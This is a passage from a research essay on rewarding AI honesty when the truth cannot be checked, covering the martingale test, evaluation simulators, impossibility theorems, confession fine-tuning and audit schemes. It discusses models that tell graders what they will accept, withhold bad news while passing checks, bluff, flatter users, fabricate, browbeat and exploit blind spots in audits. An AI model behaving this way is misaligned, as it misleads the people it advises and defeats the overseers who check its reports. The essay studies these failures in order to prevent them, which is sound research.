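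The slope was positive in 51 of 54 setups in which one model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on posts from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. With a slope of 0.103, a claim that starts at 0.9 gains about 0.08 more with each step of reasoning than one that starts at 0.1. Asking models to think critically made little difference on average.

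On forecasting questions, setups with larger scores had less accurate forecasts, which supports using the test where the truth cannot be checked. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't establish the same link for another task, deciding whether a conference should accept a paper. Passing the test proves little by itself, because a model that ignores all evidence never changes its mind and so passes with a score of exactly zero.

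*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* included the martingale test and mutual predictability among its measures, and found that training on one measure rarely helped with the others. Training on forecasting outcomes made a model's forecasts more consistent, but training on the other measures didn't make forecasts more accurate. So consistency may result from knowing the truth more than it helps a model reach it.

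### From answers to induced beliefs

Peer prediction and internal coherence both score what models say rather than what users come to believe. If every model leaves out how the start-up's options vest, each reply still predicts the others well, and users of all of them may overestimate what the options are worth. A developer could have a simulated reader estimate that value after each reply, and score those estimates against one another. This would catch a single model that misled its readers, but not a misleading omission that all the models share, and models trained on similar text and human ratings may well share many.

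The martingale property applies more directly to listeners. If a model's users tend to leave more optimistic about start-ups than when they arrived, something is wrong with the advice or with how they interpret it. A grader could measure this without knowing which start-ups will survive. Besides the slope, the grader would have to check that the average change across all users is zero, because a seller who raises every customer's estimate by 0.1 also has a slope of zero.

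A speaker can pass this test and still hide what it knows. Suppose a start-up has an even chance of surviving. Half the time the speaker has no more information, a quarter of the time it has good news that raises its estimate to 0.8, and a quarter of the time bad news that lowers it to 0.2. It passes on the good news and otherwise says nothing.

| What the speaker has | Chance | Speaker's belief | Listener who knows the policy | Listener who ignores silence |
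|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No news | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Bad news | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.575 |

A rational listener who knows that the speaker hides bad news becomes less optimistic when the speaker says nothing. The listener's average belief stays at 0.5, so the test detects no problem. But when the news is bad, the listener's belief ends at 0.4 while the speaker's is 0.2, a gap that an own-belief reward would penalize. The test would miss any policy of selective disclosure that a rational listener knows about, because the listener's beliefs average out to the prior whatever the speaker withholds.

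The test catches the speaker when the listener infers nothing from silence, because the average then rises to 0.575. Real users are probably closer to this listener, so the test is more useful in practice than in theory. But it also penalizes a speaker for correcting a common mistake. If users start out thinking that 90 percent of start-ups survive and an honest adviser puts the figure at 60 percent, their estimates will predictably fall, as they should. To distinguish this correction from manipulation, the grader would have to know how wrong the users were beforehand.

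## Training where the truth is known and relying on transfer

A developer could also leave advice out of the reward and train the model only in domains where the grader can find out the truth about every claim it scores. The model would earn reward for leaving listeners with accurate beliefs about subjects such as trivia, contracts and lab results. The developer would hope that the model is also honest when a user asks whether to leave a job.

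This proposal is the simplest to carry out because it doesn't need a belief reading or a panel of other models. Some evidence also supports it. Band and colleagues trained a model on trivia, and what it learned carried over to biomedical questions and biographies. But those also have checkable answers, and nobody can run the same test on career advice.

Friedl and colleagues contrast the problem with a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, but only because the auctioneer gives the winner the object. A deployed model gets no reward for an honest answer, so training has to produce honesty that lasts after the rewards stop.

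### Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a capable model to report what it knows, even when researchers can't check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good. Some videos look good only because someone has tampered with the camera or swapped the diamond for a fake. If the model predicts such a video correctly, it must somehow have taken the tampering or the swap into account.

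The developers want to use the model to find out whether the diamond is still there, so they add a component, the reporter, that answers questions using the model's internal computations. They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened. Two kinds of reporter would answer perfectly on those scenes. An honest reporter translates the model's conclusions about the scene into words. The other kind predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer. The two give different answers only when the tampering is too clever for a person to notice, and training includes no such scenes.

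Christiano and colleagues call the second kind a human simulator. Friedl and colleagues use the broader term evaluation simulator, because the grader may be a program or another model. An evaluation simulator gives the answer its grader would accept instead of the answer it believes. On trivia with a reliable answer key, it leaves readers with the same beliefs as an honest speaker. But when a user asks about the start-up, an honest model that expects it to fail will say so, while an evaluation simulator may tell the user to follow their ambitions because a typical grader would find that sensible.

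Better graders provide only limited help. Christiano and colleagues consider letting a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the scenes, since that person knows which trick they used. A reporter could still get full marks by working out what the best-informed person would conclude. Having AI assistants teach people more science improves the grading further, but a reporter can simulate the better-educated person too.

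Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that keep working however capable models become. Career advice may not need such a guarantee. A model that tells users what an extremely well-informed careers adviser would conclude isn't honest by the definition used here, but it would be a good adviser. The danger is greater if the model simulates a grader who knows less than it does or tends to prefer encouraging replies.

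### Two impossibility results

Friedl and colleagues state the problem mathematically, using an example about code. An engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and an agent earns a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. The developers want the agent to judge code accurately even when it contains faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

| Code | Engineer's label | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
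|---|---|---|---|
| Works, in training | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Obvious bug, in training | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Subtle bug, after training | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

One theorem covers graders who make mistakes during training. Write $Y$ for the true answer, $E$ for the grader's verdict and $\mathbf{pa}^D$ for what the agent observes. A mistake is learnable if, for some question in training,

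$$\arg\max_y \Pr(E=y\mid \mathbf{pa}^D)\ \neq\ \arg\max_y \Pr(Y=y\mid \mathbf{pa}^D)$$

In words, the agent's best guess about what the grader will say differs from its best guess about the truth. If such mistakes occur in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. (Robustly capable means that the agent earns as much reward as possible under all the training conditions.)

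Random errors don't have this effect. Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure that a piece of code has a bug, and the engineer randomly ticks the wrong box one time in ten. Saying "incorrect" then matches the label with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the honest answer is still more likely to be rewarded. But if the engineer never notices this kind of bug, the label will always be "correct", and the honest answer will never be rewarded.

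An answer key removes this problem for questions scored directly, but a reward for induced beliefs also depends on an estimate of what the listener believes. If the model that makes this estimate wrongly predicts that readers always trust a claim more when it comes with a percentage, a speaker can learn to add percentages, even if the answer key is perfect.

However, the theorem's proof shows only that the agent copies the grader's mistakes on the training questions, not what it says about other questions. It also assumes the best possible policy, which real training doesn't reach. If the engineer's blind spot affects one label in a thousand, an honest agent loses only 0.001 of reward per question on average, which might be too small a difference to affect what the agent learns. Experiments suggest that the type of error matters as well as the amount. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026)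 reports that, unlike random noise, systematic grading errors can slow training down, stop it short of its potential or make it collapse, depending on which outputs the grader gets wrong.

The other theorem assumes flawless grading throughout training. Training may still produce an evaluation simulator if the grader would make mistakes somewhere outside the training conditions and the training method does not favor some robustly capable agents over others. The proof compares two goals, giving the answer most likely to be true and giving the answer the grader will accept. As long as the grader is always right, both goals lead to the same answers, so the rewards contain no information about which goal the agent has learned, even if more questions of the same kind are added.

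### Is training indifferent?

Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Under that definition the theorem nearly restates its premise, since developers who can't rule out an evaluation simulator can't be certain of getting an honest agent. The useful part is the explanation of why the training data can't settle which agent they will get. The theorem gives no probability, so "may" could mean one training run in two or one in a million.

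In practice, training methods are more likely to produce some agents than others that earn the same reward. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first. It also discusses experiments in which strong models trained on weaker models' labels avoided some of the weaker models' errors but copied others. The strong models avoided errors more reliably after some unsupervised training related to the task, perhaps because it made the right concept easier to find.

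Christiano and colleagues suggest that the honest policy could be simpler for an adviser because the model has already worked out what is going on and only has to report it. This seems right for the diamond but less convincing for a start-up's prospects, on which the model may have formed no view until someone asked. Language models have also learned to predict what people write and then been trained on what people like, so simulating a grader's approval requires no new skill. I don't see a way to settle by argument which policy is simpler, and the answer could well differ between models.

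The developer can try to make training favor honest reporters over simulators when both fit the data. Christiano and colleagues suggest doing this with a regularizer, an extra term in the training objective. Friedl and colleagues' result applies only to training that depends on the agent's behavior, so a reward that includes a reading of the model's activations could in principle distinguish honest reporters from simulators, provided the reading tracks the model's belief and not the grader's likely verdict.

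### Questions the model may not share

Both theorems also assume shared variables, which was already doubtful for value judgments. Christiano and colleagues worry that this assumption could fail even for physical facts. A person thinks of the diamond as in the vault or out of it, while the model might track what is at every point in space. An honest reporter can convert the model's description into the person's, but someone has to specify the conversion, and there may be no simple one. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of this work, describes mapping between an AI's model of the world and a person's as the core difficulty.

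The mismatch between the model's variables and the user's could be worse for advice. In "You'd learn far more at the start-up", learning covers skills, contacts and confidence, with weights the user has never spelled out. The model might predict the user's job title in five years and still have no variable that corresponds to how much they learned. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to straightforward questions with unambiguous answers, because otherwise it would be hard to say whether the model had lied. So these difficulties arise even for questions much clearer than the ones people ask an adviser, and giving up the assumption of shared variables makes the proposal look worse.

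None of this tells us how often honesty carries over in practice, which experiments can at least partly answer.

### Honesty training on censored models

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) looked for models that hide facts without having been trained to do so for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to avoid certain political subjects. The Qwen3 models often give false answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but they occasionally give correct ones, so they have evidently learned at least some of the facts.

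The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 such subjects. They kept the 100 that one Qwen3 model answered least accurately, and used 90 of these for testing. They also collected more than 1,500 facts that good answers would contain from an uncensored model's replies, and had another model check them. Then they fine-tuned the Qwen3 models on general examples of honesty, unrelated to the censored subjects, in which an assistant answers honestly despite instructions to deceive, or admits that an earlier reply was deceptive.

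For each question, the researchers pooled ten replies and counted a fact as recovered if the replies stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. The share of facts recovered from the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 26 to 73 percent. The training data contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them before this training.

This is the most encouraging result for transfer, though part of the gain may have little to do with honesty. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and replies, also made the models more truthful, but less so than the honesty data did. When Casademunt and colleagues kept the same questions but used replies written by DeepSeek, honesty fell. They suggest that fine-tuning may simply undo the censorship training, and that some of their best techniques work by impairing a model's ability to hide information. They had also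 favored questions the model sometimes answered truthfully over questions it always refused.

If a model is too positive about start-ups because years of user ratings rewarded enthusiasm, a little fine-tuning may not easily remove the bias. The pooled figure is also higher than a user would experience, since a user normally reads one reply, not ten. None of the techniques eliminated false answers.

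### Training models to confess

In August 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li studied which examples of honesty transfer best. They used self-report fine-tuning, which trains a model on short dialogues. In each one, the assistant answers a factual question, and half of the answers are wrong. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant admits the error or confirms that the answer was right. Earlier work found that models trained this way also become more likely to reveal hidden objectives.

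The researchers compared two sources of wrong answers for the same questions. Off-policy wrong answers were ones that the model, GPT-4.1, had never given in ten attempts. On-policy wrong answers were mistakes GPT-4.1 had made. One might expect a model to learn more from confessing its own mistakes.

The opposite happened. In one test, the model was instructed to argue for an answer already written as its own and to conceal any mistake. The off-policy model confessed to wrong answers 48 percentage points more often than it falsely confessed to right ones. The difference was 5 points for the on-policy model, about the same as without any training. The gap was wider in a test where the model acted as a tutor with a secret goal, such as getting the user's email address. The off-policy model almost always admitted the goal when asked directly.

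The model's honesty spread furthest with off-policy training, but this training also made it much less reliable, probably because half of the dialogues taught it to give false answers before confessing to them. On factual questions that GPT-4.1 could answer, the off-policy model was wrong 48 percent of the time and the on-policy model 11 percent. The untrained model was wrong on 9 percent of them in one part of the post and essentially none in another.

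Chaurasia and colleagues couldn't explain why the honesty spread. Training on weakly held mistakes worked about as well as training on strongly held ones, which the model gave five times as often. The weakly held mistakes should have worked better if the on-policy model had failed to learn confession because it believed its own mistakes. Both versions also rejected wrong answers from elsewhere 89 percent of the time, so the on-policy model hadn't just learned to disown whatever it said. All these results come from a single model and mostly from single training runs, so they may not hold generally.

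Fabrication can transfer too. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, training on Old Bailey trials more than doubled the larger main model's fabrications in house sales and nutrition advice. What transfers probably depends on what the training examples teach. A model trained to name the wrong capital of a country may just learn a wrong fact, without becoming more willing to deceive. Similarly, a model rewarded for accurate trivia may learn more trivia and nothing about honesty.

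### When a checkable reward teaches bluffing

Even where a checker exists, the reward has to make honesty worth the risk. Bottman and Oblomkov, whose models learned to call underivable goals derivable, worked out when it does. In their code version, the model can either call a function correct, which no test can confirm, or call it buggy and give an input on which it fails, which a test can confirm. The reward is $b$ for "correct", whether or not it is true, and $r$ for "buggy" if the test confirms the failing input.

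If the model finds a failing input in a buggy function with probability $p$, honesty should therefore survive when

$$\frac{p\,r}{b}>1$$

One of the code models starts with a $p$ of 0.735, so the reward for a confirmed bug must be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unconfirmed "correct". Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven conditions, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in bluffing. Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also recovered, because practice with a real checker raised $p$. In four runs at a ratio of 0.95, the model bluffed more at first, but its share of honest verdicts then returned to between 68 and 85 percent. When a lottery with the same average reward replaced the checker, all four runs collapsed into bluffing.

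Raising the reward for honesty works only up to a point. At a ratio of 3, the two code models learned to find fault too readily and called only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs correct, down from 80 and 74 percent before training. It helped to start with a high reward and lower it once the model had become better at finding bugs. On the harder logic puzzles, a model trained this way stayed at least 67 percent honest under a reward that reduced an otherwise identical model's honesty to between 4 and 15 percent.

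An adviser faces a similar choice. It could lose reward for saying "the start-up will probably run out of money by spring", but never for saying "it depends on what you want from your career". Training on checkable cases could teach a model to prefer the safe answer unless the reward for a good forecast makes up for the risk. If that reward is too large, the adviser might make forecasts nobody needs. Bottman and Oblomkov used models with at most 3.8 billion parameters and say their threshold is untested on open-ended tasks.

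### Telling the model who is grading

Since a model may learn to simulate its grader anyway, Harris and colleagues propose using that simulation. In evaluation-conditioned training, each training prompt describes the grader, including its faults. After training, the developer describes a better grader instead and hopes the model will give answers that grader would rate highly.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on political writing from four slanted editorial profiles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each training prompt included a label naming the profile. At test time, they used the label "UNBIASED", which the model hadn't seen in training. A judge model rated 64.8 percent of its paired answers even-handed, compared with 49.8 percent after training without labels and 49.4 percent with shuffled labels. The original Llama, without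 the slanted training, scored 82 percent when given the same instruction. Labeling the profiles therefore prevented a little under half of the drop in even-handedness that unlabeled training caused.

The other experiment tested sycophancy in arithmetic. A user gave an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and a Qwen model had to say whether it was right. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing. The value $s$, called the grader's "suggestibility", ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. If its values were evenly spread, agreeing with a wrong answer earned the same reward on average as correcting it, so a model that couldn't see $s$ could always agree without lowering its expected reward.

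Training with labels that showed how suggestible the grader was, then setting those labels to zero at test time, reduced false agreement from 47.9 to 21.6 percent of problems and raised accuracy from 51.5 to 73.8 percent. These figures are averages over nine runs. The model learned to use the label in six of them and remained sycophantic in the other three.

The arithmetic experiment is less relevant to advice than it first appears. Whenever $s$ was below 1, the reward already favored telling the truth, so the model had plenty of practice at honesty before the test. The grader also knew the sum. A developer training on advice has no honest examples of that kind, only different sorts of opinion. The political experiment is closer to advice, but "unbiased" there means what readers see as balanced. A model asked to satisfy a grader who knows exactly what is best for the user might report its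 own view, or might write what people imagine such a grader would like. Harris and colleagues don't test which happens.

### Scoring only the checkable claims

Most advice mixes claims a grader can check with claims it can't, so a developer could score the checkable ones and ignore the rest. In the reply about the start-up, the checkable claims would be those about the salary, the savings and the funding round. The advantage is that the model trains on real advice, so its honesty has to generalize less far than it would from trivia.

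The unscored claims are still rewarded, though, because companies also train models on users' ratings, which depend on the whole reply. Suppose a recruiting model earns 1 if the user takes the job and loses 2 for each checkable fact the user ends up getting wrong. Lying about the salary earns 1 − 2 = −1 even if it works. Giving the correct figures and then promising that the user will learn more than at any other company earns 1 if it works. Raising the penalty from 2 to 20 doesn't change this, since the promise is never scored. Training will therefore favor persuasive claims that the grader can't check.

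Wei and colleagues found that browbeating was associated with large shifts in belief in their trials. They also found that making the models better at detecting fabrications didn't reliably make the models' persuasion more honest. Browbeating can be done without any checkable claims, as in "I urge you to update your belief," so a fact-checker could miss it.

In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) built a game around this mixture. A sender describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, combining facts the receiver can verify with claims it can't. The receiver has a limited budget for checks, and the sender is penalized if a reliable check exposes a lie. Five language models played both roles without being trained for the game. As the researchers varied what could be verified, the senders shifted between inventing checkable facts, exaggerating uncheckable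 ones and leaving things out. A model trained in such a setting would presumably adapt even more closely to what its grader checks.

In one extreme case economists have studied, all evidence is easy to show and verify. A seller who stays silent then looks suspicious, so even mediocre sellers disclose their evidence. Mahmud and colleagues point out that this breaks down when checking is difficult or some facts can't be verified, because silence could then mean many things. A user who has never heard of vesting won't find it suspicious that a chatbot doesn't mention it.

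They also note that one strong, checkable fact can change beliefs about things nobody has checked. This could make partial scoring backfire. If training makes the salary figures reliable, users who verify them have more reason to trust the same reply's claims about what they'd learn, even though the training did nothing to make those claims more honest.

Rewarding a model for the number of correct statements it makes has a simpler problem, which is that the model could raise its score with filler. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines a reward based on the number of claims that sources support, under which a true but irrelevant claim earned about as much as a useful one. An adviser rewarded this way could score higher by reciting the start-up's address and founding date.

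A reward for induced beliefs avoids some of this. After the simulated user has read the reply, the grader can ask about checkable facts that the reply never mentioned, such as what the options would be worth if the user left after a year, which can be checked against the offer letter. Choosing these questions at random, after the model has written its reply, makes it harder for the model to be honest only about the facts that will be scored. The questions also catch misleading impressions created by unscored claims, if those claims affect beliefs about something checkable. For example, the vague claim "Money won't be a problem" may lead the user to overestimate how long their savings will last. The reward would still miss the promise about learning, because that promise needn't change any belief that the grader can check.

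### Later outcomes and occasional audits

Some claims can be checked later. *RLHS* (2025) simulates outcomes during training. In its experiments with consultancy chatbots, a simulated user talks to the chatbot, makes a decision and sees the result before giving feedback. A rating given straight after the conversation rewards a chatbot for making the user expect a good result, whether or not one follows. Simulating outcomes works well if the simulator has the correct outcome, as it would for a product whose features are listed. For the start-up, the simulated outcome is a guess, and training rewards the chatbot for agreeing with it.

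Real outcomes would be better evidence, but a developer could follow up only a fraction of the forecasts. In theory, following up one in twenty at random is enough if the penalty is multiplied by twenty, because each forecast then has the same expected penalty as if all of them were followed up. The model can't tell which forecasts will be checked, so it has reason to be honest in all of them. In practice, the rare, large penalties add a lot of noise. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tested corrections of this kind for audits of automatically graded tasks and advises against applying them to individual rewards in standard GRPO. In one of its two environments, the added randomness made the trained model less accurate.

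The recommended approach uses a small budget of careful checks on answers that have already passed a weak one. If a passing answer earns $a$ and a failing answer $b$, an answer caught cheating receives $2b-a$, which puts it as far below a failure as a pass is above. Merely taking the reward away wouldn't be enough. With audits at random at a rate $q$, a cheat that earned $b$ when caught would still average more than $b$. With the stronger penalty, its average is

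$$(1-q)\,a+q\,(2b-a)=b+(1-2q)(a-b)$$

which is below $b$ only if $q$ exceeds one half. Random audits at that rate would be expensive, so *Audit Where Hacks Pay* directs them. It audits whole groups of answers to the same prompt, starting with the groups in which the fewest answers passed the weak check. Under GRPO, a successful cheat gains most when few other answers in its group pass.

An expert could audit advice in a similar way, reading a sample of replies for problems the automatic grader doesn't score, such as missing facts, vague reassurance and pressure. The expert might notice that a reply never explains vesting, or that the model tells every user they're ready for a change. That would cover much of what partial scoring misses. But *Audit Where Hacks Pay* assumes that the careful check is reliable, and warns that training would push a model toward any blind spots in that check. This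 is a concern for expert audits because human advisers have many blind spots.
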